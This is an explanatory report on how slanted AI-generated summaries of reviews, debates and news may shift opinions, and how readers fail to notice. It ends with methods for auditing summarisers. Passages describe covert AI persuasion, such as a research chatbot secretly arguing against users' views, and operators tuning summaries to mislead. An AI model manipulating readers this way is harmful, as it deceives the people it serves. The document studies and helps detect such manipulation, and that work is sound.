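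Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle. For summaries of harms, the top position added 0.17 to the effect. It made no significant difference to intentions or policy support, so moving a slanted summary down the page probably wouldn't make it harmless.

The summaries had more influence on people who trusted AI. Summaries of benefits significantly changed attitudes only among participants who rated their trust above about 3.4 out of 6, and summaries of harms changed policy support only above roughly the same level. Each extra point of familiarity with a topic, on a six-point scale, reduced the effect of a benefit summary on attitudes by 0.19 of a point. Familiarity made little difference to the effect of summaries of harms. However, participants rated their familiarity after reading the page, so the page may have influenced those ratings.

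Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, also tested summaries, but on more political subjects. Their 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 people stopped work, and a series of student protests in 1968 for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. Some read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which had written one version without political instructions, one with a liberal framing and one with a conservative framing. All the AI versions were factually accurate.

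Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

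The default version, which the model wrote without political instructions or a request to persuade, had half the effect of the deliberately liberal one. This result is less secure than the others because Shu and colleagues found no significant effect of the default version when they analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Wikipedia may also have its own slant, so the comparison can't show which account was fairer.

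The liberal framing moved all three groups by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 of a point. The conservative framing significantly moved only conservatives, by 0.17. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own leaning. If so, an operator could more easily slant a summary in the direction its model already leans. But the experiment covered only two events and one model, which is now old.

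### Summaries beside a discussion

Fewer experiments have used summaries of opinions. Govers and colleagues found that participants conformed more to a majority when a summary gave the majority's size as a percentage. Heseltine and colleagues studied what people write after seeing a summary, in two preregistered experiments where participants could join simulated conversations about social problems.

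The AI summaries improved the quality of participants' comments without systematically making them more toxic or negative. They also reduced engagement with the conversations and made the comments more similar in meaning to the summaries. Heseltine and colleagues conclude that a summary acts as an anchor, a starting point that influences how people express their political arguments.

People can echo a summary without agreeing with it. Suppose a summary of the debate about closing a street says that supporters want cleaner air and opponents worry about access for disabled drivers. A supporter who would have written about road deaths may write about clean air, and an opponent who would have written about lost trade may write about access. Both comments resemble the summary more closely, but neither person has changed sides. The experiments are therefore good evidence that summaries influence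 which arguments people make, but not that they influence which side people take.

Influencing which arguments people make could still help someone slant a debate. As with product reviews, if one summary leaves out a point, fewer people may raise it in the comments used for the next summary.

### How a small bias could grow in a network

Opinions can also spread from person to person after an AI system has altered them. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who audited X's "Explain this post" feature, modeled this process mathematically. In their model, the AI alters individual posts, for instance by "improving" them before other people read them, and a small bias can grow as people influence one another. The model doesn't cover summaries, which replace many posts with a single text.

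Each person in the model has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), which changes in rounds. Person i's opinion in the next round is:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(0) is person i's initial opinion. The stubbornness λᵢ is the weight i keeps giving to that opinion, and the remaining 1 − λᵢ goes to i's neighbours in the network. Wᵢⱼ is neighbour j's share of i's attention, and these shares add up to 1. The term yⱼ(t) is the AI-altered version of j's current opinion that i sees. Without the AI, i would see j's real opinion, and the equation would be the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard description of social influence that researchers have tested in experiments with people.

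In the simplest version, the AI turns an opinion x into:

y = mx + (1 − m)ν

The share of the original opinion that the AI keeps is m, and ν is the neutral point, the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, the AI moves every post a fifth of the way towards 0.7. A mildly opposed post moves from 0.4 to 0.46, and an enthusiastic one moves from 0.9 to 0.86.

Suppose that opinions average 0.5 and that everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3. The AI's one-off bias is the amount by which it changes the average post before anyone has influenced anyone else:

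(1 − m)(ν − average opinion) = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

People give 70 per cent of the weight to their neighbours, so in the first round the average opinion rises by 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028. In the second round, people's posts already reflect that rise. The AI preserves 80 per cent of it and adds another 0.04, so the total rise becomes 0.7 × (0.04 + 0.8 × 0.028), or about 0.044. After the third round it is 0.052. Each round adds 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 times as much as the one before, so the total settles at 0.028 / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.064.

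The average opinion ends up at about 0.564 instead of 0.5. The final shift is 1.59 times the one-off bias, as Tsirtsis and colleagues' general formula for the multiplier gives:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) = 0.7 / 0.44 = 1.59

The bias grows because the AI alters each new round of posts, including posts by people already influenced by earlier alterations. Stubbornness limits this growth by pulling people back towards their original opinions. In the table, only the stubbornness differs.

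| Stubbornness | Multiplier | Final shift in average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.129 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.033 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.016 |

The final shift exceeds the one-off bias the AI put into the posts only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which in this example requires a stubbornness below about 0.44.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on part of the real Twitter network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections. They based the AI's edits on those Gemma 3 12B had made in their earlier tests. When 60 per cent of users let the AI edit their posts about abortion, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias, the largest ratio across the populations they tried. However, a ratio can be high simply because the one-off bias is tiny. The shift itself was largest when the two sides started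 almost equal and the AI favoured the smaller one.

The formula for the multiplier assumes that everyone is equally stubborn, that the AI alters every post and that influence is balanced, as it is when friends affect each other equally. The simulations relax these assumptions, but in both the formula and the simulations, people always move towards the posts they see and give a post the same weight whether or not AI has edited it. No news event or campaign interrupts the process. Tsirtsis and colleagues say a large study of real users would be needed to confirm the effect.

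A slanted summary might spread bias faster than edited posts would, because everyone who opens a discussion reads the same text, or more slowly, because readers can compare the summary with the posts beneath it. The model doesn't show which is more likely.

### The case for small effects

These results leave room to doubt that slanted summaries would change many votes. In the search experiment, participants were paid to look at a page whose links didn't work. They gave their opinions immediately after reading and were not asked again a week later. The median participant finished the whole study in under five minutes. An effect that appears in those conditions may be much weaker, or gone, by the time people vote.

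The best evidence about everyday use comes from a study of a chatbot rather than of summaries. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 registered American voters who used a chatbot that the researchers had built to resemble popular ones. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation.

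Eight weeks of using a covertly persuasive chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. The covert chatbot changed support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points. Studies that require people to read or discuss a political text may therefore greatly overstate its effect on people who don't have to engage with it.

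One reason for the small effect was that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations with the covert group, and 40 per cent of that group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But the attitudes of people who encountered the argument also changed very little, by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot many openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those likely to give it few, but were no more persuaded.

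The effect may also have faded quickly. It was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so the comparison is only suggestive. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, but three weeks later the shift had shrunk to 0.101.

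Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. Research on political campaigns also gives reason to expect small effects. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported in 2018 that, across 49 field experiments, campaign contact did little to persuade voters in general elections. In 2020 Alexander Coppock and colleagues found small effects in 59 experiments on political advertising, whatever the message or audience.

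Voters also hear about an issue from news reports, relatives, colleagues and candidates, so one summary is a small part of what they know. Suspicion of bias reduces its influence further. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested chatbots that corrected people's misconceptions. A strong warning that the model favoured the opposing party made the chatbot 28 per cent less persuasive, and a lighter warning made it 23 per cent less so. Most of the persuasive effect remained, but political opponents of a platform's owner might be warier of the platform's summaries than these figures suggest.

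Ordinary summaries may make political material less partisan. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles by the AI features in three web browsers. These were again summaries of information rather than of people's opinions. About 31 per cent of ideologically slanted articles received a less slanted summary, while about 5 per cent of neutral articles received a slanted one.

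However, the browsers toned down 41 per cent of articles that favoured Republicans but only 23 per cent of those hostile to them. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may reflect differences in how the articles expressed their views. They didn't test how the summaries affected readers. Moderation is also less desirable in an opinion summary, because making people sound milder than they are misreports their views.

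Of these field studies, only Liu and Zhang's examined opinion summaries on a working platform. They found no significant effect on the tone of later Weibo posts.

### Replies to the case for small effects

One of the covert chatbot's main difficulties was that it could mention basic income only in conversations where doing so was plausible. Opinion summaries avoid this because a summary of a debate about basic income appears to people who have already opened that debate. The Weibo summaries had this advantage, but users had to scroll and click to read them.

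This answers only part of the sceptic's case, since the chatbot also had little effect on people who did encounter its argument. Velez and colleagues offer one possible explanation, that a brief mention of basic income in a conversation about something else is much weaker than a sustained conversation full of information. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open one. An opinion summary is also brief, but it is entirely about the issue, as were the 100-word search summaries, which moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A slanted summary may well have a larger immediate effect on its readers than the covert chatbot had, but nobody has tested this on a working platform.

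The sceptic's point about competing sources depends on people consulting them. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded their Google searches for two weeks and, for some of them, hid the AI summaries that Google shows with its results. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, 38 per cent fewer than the 0.61 for those who couldn't. The difference occurred mainly when the summary was at the top of the page. The study measured clicks, not attitudes, but it suggests that a summary can reduce people's contact with sources that might correct it.

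Frequent everyday exposure can also affect political feelings. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day field experiment with 1,256 users of X. Reordering participants' feeds to show more or less content that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents changed how they felt about the other party. The experiment did not involve summaries, but it shows that the selection and order of other people's posts can influence at least feelings about opponents, even outside a laboratory.

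Scale is another reason to take small effects seriously. Google's AI summaries reach more than 2 billion users, according to Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026). Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. Suppose all 100,000 adults in a city vote on closing a street, and 50,400 are in favour. If a slanted summary led 401 supporters to vote against it, the closure would be defeated. However, a service with a huge audience may have few readers for its summary of any particular debate. If only a tenth of the city's adults read the summary, it would have to change the votes of about 8 per cent of the supporters among them.

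Small effects might also accumulate. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Daniel Karell, the history study's senior author, calls its effects "modest" but says they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. Velez and colleagues ran seven weekly surveys during their experiment and found no significant effect at any point and no clear growth. But only a third of the covert group had encountered the argument after five weeks, so these surveys are a weak test of the effects of repeated exposure.

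A slanted summary may have the best chance of changing opinions on a local or new issue. Residents may be undecided about a street closure, they will find few polls or news reports about it, and a few hundred votes could decide it. In the search experiment, praise was more persuasive to people who knew less about the topic, which gives this idea some support. Weak opinions are evidently not enough, though, because many Americans had no firm view on basic income and the covert chatbot still barely moved them. The summary would also have to reach people while they were thinking about the issue, which is more likely if it appears above the discussion they came to read.

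## Whether readers notice

The argument's last premise is that readers do not notice a slant, or do not correct for it. A shopper who reads the gentler kettle summary may find it suspiciously one-sided, scroll down and read some reviews, or assume that shops prefer flattering opinions and discount the praise. If any of these corrects the shopper's impression, the summary does not mislead them, so the premise holds only if all three fail for a fair number of people.

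### Judging a summary by its text

Shandilya and colleagues tested whether people can tell fair summaries from unfair ones. They used 50 tweets about the 2016 American presidential election, with 17 on the Democratic side, 17 on the Republican side and 16 neutral. A program made 15-tweet summaries with different political balances, ranging from six tweets for each party to 12 for one and none for the other. The researchers did the same with 50 tweets about the MeToo movement, half by men and half by women. Six judges rated the 21 summaries on a four-point scale from "very fair" to "very unfair".

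For the election, the verdicts closely followed the political balance of the summaries. Most judges called the lopsided summaries very unfair and the balanced ones very fair. For MeToo, the verdicts were unrelated to the balance of men and women. The judges did not know who had written the tweets and apparently couldn't tell from the text. They said they had mainly considered how well each summary covered the opinions.

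The researchers built a score on this idea, which they called Perceived Opinion Bias. The judges listed every distinct opinion in the tweets, then marked how well each summary represented each opinion: completely (1), somewhat adequately (0.5), inadequately (−0.5) or not at all (−1). If Gᵢⱼ is judge i's mark for opinion j in summary S, the average over the N judges is:

Cⱼ(S) = (1/N) Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ(S)

The bias score is the Gini coefficient of these averages, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when a summary represents every opinion equally well. If a hotel summary scored 1 for comfort, 0.5 for noise and 0 for illness, its bias score would be 0.44.

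The score agreed well with the judges' verdicts. It correlated with the share of judges who called a summary "very unfair" at 0.84 and 0.74 for two sets of election summaries and at 0.94 for MeToo. ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the words a summary shares with summaries made by people, did worse, correlating with "very fair" verdicts at between 0.51 and 0.64. ROUGE scores were also similar for a balanced election summary and one with no Democratic tweets.

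Some of the agreement was expected because the same six people supplied both the marks and the verdicts. The equal-coverage standard is also built into the score. The usual formula for the Gini coefficient doesn't work when the average is zero or negative, which is possible with these marks, and the published definition doesn't cover that case.

A bigger problem for the premise is that the judges had read all 50 tweets and written down the opinions in them before they saw any summary. Their success suggests that people recognise an unfair summary when they know what it leaves out, but ordinary readers usually don't know that.

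Ordinary readers have some background knowledge, so they are more likely to notice when an operator leaves out a whole side of a familiar argument than when it leaves out an unexpected complaint. Anyone who followed the 2016 election knew that both candidates had millions of supporters, so a summary with nothing from one side would have looked odd even to someone who had read none of the tweets. But a shopper has no reason to expect complaints about a kettle's lid.

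False balance may be even harder to notice because it looks like fairness. In the election data, the two sides were equal, so a summary with six tweets from each was right by most standards. If 40 of the 50 tweets had favoured one candidate, the same summary would have badly misrepresented them, but a reader who hadn't seen the tweets would probably have thought it was balanced. In the experiment by Govers and colleagues, narrative summaries made polarised threads seem balanced even though participants could also read the comments.

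People who have read a source may still not notice when a summary misrepresents it. PsyPost describes a 2025 experiment in which people read an article and then either discussed it with a chatbot or read a summary of it. Some of the chatbots and summaries included false details. The misleading chatbots produced the most false memories, and people who talked to them also became less confident about things they remembered correctly. The experiment tested recall only immediately afterwards.

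Most of this does not apply to opinion summaries. The chatbots made false statements, but a summary can be slanted without any. They also interfered with people's memories of a text, and readers of an opinion summary have usually never seen the source. The experiment is still a reason to be careful about generalizing from the election judges, who knew their task was to look for unfairness. People who have read the source but aren't looking for problems may well miss them.

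### Whether readers check the sources

Tripadvisor defended its summaries partly by saying that readers can click through to the reviews. The best measurements of how often people click through from a summary to its sources come from Google's AI Overviews, which summarise web pages rather than opinions.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. When a results page had a summary, people clicked on a source cited in it in 1 per cent of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 per cent of visits to pages without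 one.

These comparisons could partly reflect what people were searching for. Google produced a summary for 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word but only 8 per cent of searches of one or two words, and a question may need only a short answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, allowing for the length and wording of each search and for individual habits. People still clicked on results less often when a summary appeared, though the gap was smaller for longer searches.

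The figure of 1 per cent may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted clicks on at most three of a summary's sources and collected the search pages in April, by which time some summaries could have changed. According to Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews*, a usability study by Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk found that 19 per cent of people searching on phones and 7.4 per cent of those on desktop computers clicked on a citation. These seem to be shares of people rather than of visits, which would explain much of the difference, since one person may make dozens of searches and check a source once.

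The same study found that the median user scrolled through only 30 per cent of the summary. If people read review summaries the same way, many will miss a complaint in the last sentence, even if the summary is complete.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which a browser extension hid Google's summaries from some users, is better evidence that summaries make people click less. According to PPC Land, they estimated in a June 2026 revision that summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 per cent, slightly more than in the first version, and increased searches ending without any click by 34.5 per cent. The effect seemed stronger among older people and those who felt comfortable with AI tools. In the search experiment on health topics, people who trusted AI were also the most easily influenced, so the readers who most need to check a summary may be the least likely to do so.

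Agarwal and Sen also found that people who saw no summaries for two weeks were as satisfied with their searches as everyone else, and that participants generally did not work out what the experiment had changed. The extension had moved the other results up to fill the gap, and a paragraph that omits an opinion has no visible gap either.

Surveys suggest that people check more often, though reports of the same survey appear to disagree. For its *Digital News Report* for 2026, the Reuters Institute asked people about using chatbots for news. PPC Land reports that 4 per cent "always" or "often" click through to the sources, compared with 19 per cent for search results. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, puts the figure at 42 per cent of chatbot users. Both figures could be right if the 4 per cent refers to everyone surveyed, since about 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news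 each week, and 42 per cent of 10 per cent is roughly 4 per cent. Those who click say they mainly want to verify the information or learn about the publication, and such checks could expose a slant. But these are people's own accounts, and many probably remember the times they checked better than the times they didn't.

Review summaries are easier to check than search summaries because the reviews are often on the same page. The 1 per cent figure therefore probably understates how often shoppers see some of the underlying opinions. A shopper can discover a common fault by reading only a few reviews. If 35 per cent of the kettle's reviews mention the lid, someone who reads ten at random has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one complaint, and will see three or four on average.

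Readers are less likely to notice when a summary leaves out a rare danger. If 2 per cent of a hotel's many reviews mention food poisoning, a guest who reads ten at random has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing one that does. The guest would have to read about 149 to have a 95 per cent chance. In practice, people don't choose reviews at random. They usually start with those at the top, and the company that wrote the summary also decides which reviews appear there.

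### What a suspicious reader should conclude

A reader who never checks the reviews could still discount a summary from a company with something to sell. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that rational buyers will discount sellers' claims so heavily that sellers gain nothing by hiding bad news.

Suppose that five hotels satisfy 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent of their guests, and that each can publish its true figure or say nothing. If none of them publishes, a traveller who knows the range expects 50 per cent from any of them, so the best hotel gains by publishing its 90 per cent. The silent hotels then average 40 per cent, so the hotel with 70 per cent publishes too. That lowers the average to 30, so the hotel with 50 per cent publishes, and then to 20, so the hotel with 30 per cent publishes. Only the worst hotel stays silent, and travellers can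 infer that its figure is 10 per cent.

Economists call this unravelling. It requires that publishing costs nothing, that hotels can't lie, that travellers know each hotel has a figure, and that they draw the right conclusion when a hotel doesn't publish it. Opinion summaries don't fit the theory neatly because a summary has room for only a few opinions. An honest operator may leave one out for lack of space, so a reader who treated every omission as bad news would be too suspicious.

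How suspicious a reader should be depends on how the summariser chose which opinions to show. Suppose 20 people review a product and a summary shows five of their opinions, all favourable. Before reading the summary, the reader considers every number of favourable opinions from 0 to 20 equally likely.

If the five favourable opinions are a random sample of the 20, a standard result in probability gives each of the other 15 a 6/7 chance of being favourable. The expected number of favourable opinions is then 5 + 15 × 6/7, or about 17.9 out of 20 (89 per cent).

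If the summariser picked the five opinions because they were favourable, readers can infer only that at least five favourable opinions exist. This rules out totals from 0 to 4 and leaves those from 5 to 20 equally likely. The average of the remaining totals is 12.5, or about 63 per cent of the 20 opinions. If the summariser would have shown every favourable opinion it had, as the unravelling argument implies, there are only five.

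| How the summariser chose the five opinions | Expected share favourable | Chance that most are favourable |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 89% | 99% |
| Because they were favourable | 63% | 63% |
| By showing every favourable opinion | 25% | 0% |

The reader who wrongly assumes the sample is random overestimates the favourable share by 27 percentage points. The error in their confidence is larger, since they are almost certain that most reviewers liked the product when the evidence supports odds of only about five to three.

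Readers rarely know how a summariser chose which opinions to show, but they can allow for the possibility of selection. If a summary shows five opinions and all are favourable, that is evidence of selection. Five opinions drawn at random would all be favourable one time in six, whereas a summariser that shows only praise could find five favourable opinions 16 times in 21. A reader who starts out thinking the two kinds of summariser equally likely should end up 82 per cent sure that this one selects praise, and should estimate that 67 per cent of all the opinions are favourable.

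An operator can exploit this reasoning by including a complaint. If the summary shows four favourable opinions and one unfavourable one, the same reader concludes that the summariser doesn't show only praise, treats the opinions as a random sample and estimates 74 per cent, which is higher than the estimate they would have made from praise alone. Careful readers may therefore be easier to mislead with a summary that seems balanced, such as one that says "some" customers had problems with the lid.

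### How people treat what they cannot see

Experiments suggest that many people treat evidence that someone has chosen to show them as if it were a random sample, even when they have all the information they need to correct for the selection. Economists call this "selection neglect".

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) paid participants to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess, and added numbers from the other side only if it had fewer than three to show. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin.

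For example, the first number might be 130, and the participant might guess "above". If the other five are 110, 130, 150, 50 and 90, the computer shows the first three and hides the last two. The participant can work out that both hidden numbers must be below 100, so they average 70, and that the best estimate is 110. Someone who averages only the visible numbers will answer 130.

A control group received the same information, but the computer showed the average for that side, 70 or 130, in place of each number it would have hidden. The two groups' estimates differed considerably, although a perfect reasoner would have given the same answers in both. People tended to estimate too high if they had first guessed "above" and too low if they had guessed "below".

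Among participants whose answers followed a stable pattern, 87 per cent either allowed fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. The average effect of a slanted summary could hide a similar split among readers, with some fooled entirely and others not at all.

Enke then investigated whether people found the correction too hard or never thought of making it. In one version, the computer hid four of eight numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for and participants only had to remember what an unseen number would be on average. Many still averaged only the visible numbers. In another, Enke made the visible numbers harder to average while keeping the hidden ones just as easy to work out, and neglect increased. Reminding participants to think about the hidden numbers reduced neglect by about half. These results suggest that for many people the missing evidence doesn't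 come to mind, especially when they are busy with the evidence they have.

Shoppers are less able than these participants to notice selection in most respects. They seldom know how a summariser selects opinions or how many it has left out, and someone comparing six kettles already has plenty of visible evidence to think about. But shoppers know that shops want to sell things, whereas the participants had no such reason to suspect a computer drawing numbers.

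Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested a situation with such a motive. One player, the sender, had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another, the receiver, who then acted on what they knew. Senders revealed good news, as the theory predicts, but they also withheld bad news, which would have been pointless if receivers had assumed the worst. Many receivers were not suspicious enough, and senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to be more gullible.

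Receivers fell short in this way when they did not get repeated feedback, and shoppers get little feedback about summaries. A customer whose kettle lid breaks may blame bad luck and never find out how many other buyers had the same problem. Operators get far better feedback because they can compare the sales that different summaries produce. They should therefore be quicker to learn how much readers overlook than readers are to learn what operators leave out.

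How much readers are misled also depends on the skill of whoever selects the evidence. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people could learn from others' results. The bias was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. This makes sense if people see results only from investments that others chose to make. Skilled investors avoid bad investments, so their results look better and are a poorer guide to investments in general. For the same reason, a summariser that is better at finding appealing opinions would mislead a naive reader more.

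### Warnings and hidden influence

If readers don't think about missing evidence, a warning might prompt them to. A label saying that AI wrote a text seems unlikely to do this. Amazon's summaries end with a line stating that they come "from the text of customer reviews", with no explanation of how the system chose what to include.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared an AI label with a disclosure that a chatbot was trying to persuade people about a policy. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion, as warnings did in the experiment on perceived political bias. The label could have given participants little new information, because 98 per cent of those who saw no label also knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30 per cent of the people without a label mistakenly remembered seeing one. Of those who received the disclosure about intent, 79 per cent recalled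 it later in the same session, so about a fifth had missed or forgotten it.

These chatbots argued openly for a position, but research on writing assistants suggests that warnings may help less when an influence is harder to see. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a GPT-3-generation assistant that suggested phrases favouring one side. The suggestions shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Many users did not realise that the assistant was one-sided.

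Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, later found similar shifts on other public issues in two experiments with more than 2,500 people. Most participants were unaware of the bias, and warning them about it before or after they wrote did not reduce its effect.

Writing is a more active task than reading a summary, and people may come to believe an argument partly because they just put it into their own words. The size of the shift is therefore a poor guide to how far a summary could move opinion. The failure to notice the slant is more relevant, because each suggestion was a reasonable phrase and the slant appeared only in the pattern of suggestions, much as it does in the kettle summary.

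Wang and colleagues gave participants positive or negative versions of Amazon's review summaries and, in an exploratory analysis, looked at whether people recognise a summary's influence on them. After judging each product, participants ranked the description, the AI summary and the customer reviews by how helpful they had been. The researchers compared these rankings with how much each source had actually changed the participant's ratings.

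Participants preferred the reviews by a wide margin. One wrote, "I listen to people over AI." They ranked the more influential source higher in about two-thirds of cases. In about 28 per cent, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more, and in only about 5 per cent did they make the opposite mistake.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as unrecognised reliance on AI, but part of it may come from how they measured influence. Suppose a shopper reads a positive summary, raises a rating by one point, then reads positive reviews and doesn't change it again. Under their measure, the whole change is attributed to the summary. The shopper could still be right to call the reviews more helpful, because the reviews alone might have raised the rating just as much. A person can also find a source unhelpful while knowing that it influenced them.

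The participants' comments give a rough idea of whether a contradiction between the summary and the reviews made them suspicious. When the two agreed, 89 per cent of responses indicated that the participant had enough information to decide. When one was positive and the other negative, the share fell only to 81 per cent. Some participants, however, asked for evidence that would expose a slant, such as the distribution of star ratings or more reviews from the other side.

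This comes close to the situation in the premise, but Wang and colleagues did not ask participants whether the summary misrepresented the reviews, and their slanted summaries were far from subtle. A direct test would give people either a fair summary or a subtly slanted one, based on the same reviews, and ask them how well they thought it represented the reviews before they had read any. If both groups gave the same answer, readers could not detect the slant from the text alone, and their only protection would be their willingness to check the reviews or their general distrust of whoever wrote the summary.

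## How slanted summaries can be detected, corrected and regulated

If readers can't tell from a summary's text that it is slanted, someone else has to compare it with the opinions it describes. A researcher, a journalist, a regulator or the operator's own staff could do this by following much the same steps, but only the operator's staff can be sure of having everything they need.

### Auditing a summariser

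An auditor should choose a standard of fairness before looking at any summaries, because an operator can usually find some standard that a given summary meets. If the operator has published its own standard, the auditor can hold the operator to it.

The auditor then saves a copy of the input pool on the day the summary appears. People delete posts and add reviews, so a summary that was fair when it was published may later misrepresent the pool even though no one slanted it.

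Next, a program or a team of people labels each opinion in the pool. Programs make mistakes, which can look like a slant if they mostly go one way. Suppose a share p of the posts about closing a street are in favour. If the program correctly labels a share a of the favourable posts and a share b of the unfavourable ones, it will report that the favourable share is:

r = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

In the street example, 400 of 1,000 posts were in favour, so p is 0.4. A program that is right about 90 per cent of supporters but only 80 per cent of opponents would report 48 per cent support. To correct this, the auditor has people label a few hundred of the posts, uses their labels to estimate a and b, and works backwards:

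p = (r + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Here that gives 0.28 / 0.7, or 40 per cent.

Asking a language model whether a summary is representative saves time, but an auditor should check any automated judge against people's ratings before relying on it. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, general-purpose models' ratings agreed only weakly with people's, although those models dated from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better. A judge model trained by the researchers was better at ranking summarisers than at rating single summaries. Its ranking of five models for neutrality had a correlation of 0.9 with the human ranking. For representativeness the correlation was 0.6, which could easily be chance with only five models.

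Once the pool is labelled, the auditor compares it with the sample that the language model received. The sampler in the street example passed on 140 posts, 80 of them in favour. A random sample of that size would contain about 56 favourable posts, and 95 per cent of such samples would contain between 45 and 67, so 80 is very unlikely to have occurred by chance. A sample of nine posts on one topic provides almost no evidence. But if the samples for 200 topics were on average three percentage points more favourable than their pools, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

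The auditor then compares the summary with the sample, noting which opinions the summary includes, their order and the quantity words used to describe them. To measure the effect of the wording, the auditor can show the summary to people who have seen nothing else and ask them what share of the posts were in favour. If they read "Most people support the plan" and guess 80 per cent when the sample had 57, the wording has added 23 percentage points. Keeping this comparison separate from the previous one, as Liu and Zhang did for Weibo, shows whether an error came from the sampling or the writing.

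An auditor can test whether the order of the posts affects the summary by running the summariser many times on the same posts in the same order, then many times with the posts shuffled. A language model's output varies a little even when the input is identical, so only extra variation in the shuffled runs counts as an effect of order.

Swapping names can reveal favouritism. If a summariser receives the same 200 kettle reviews twice, once under the shop's own brand and once under a rival's, both summaries should treat complaints about broken lids the same way. This test works even if the auditor doesn't know the summariser's instructions.

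An auditor who does have the instructions can remove them one at a time to see which causes a slant, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did in their audit of X. This method can miss instructions that have the same effect. If either of two sentences is enough to make a summariser favour praise, removing only one won't remove the slant, so neither will seem to matter. Testing every combination would solve this, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from 16 for four instructions to more than a million for 20.

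### What outsiders can't test

| Test | What the auditor needs | Can an outsider do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the pool with the summary | All the reviews or posts | Usually, if the site lets people collect them |
| Compare the pool with the sample | A list of what the model received | Only if the operator reveals it |
| Shuffle the input or swap names | A way to run the summariser on chosen text | Rarely |
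| Remove instructions | The instructions and the same model | Only if the operator reveals both |
| Find out why the operator chose this version | Internal tests, messages and sales figures | Only with legal powers or a leak |

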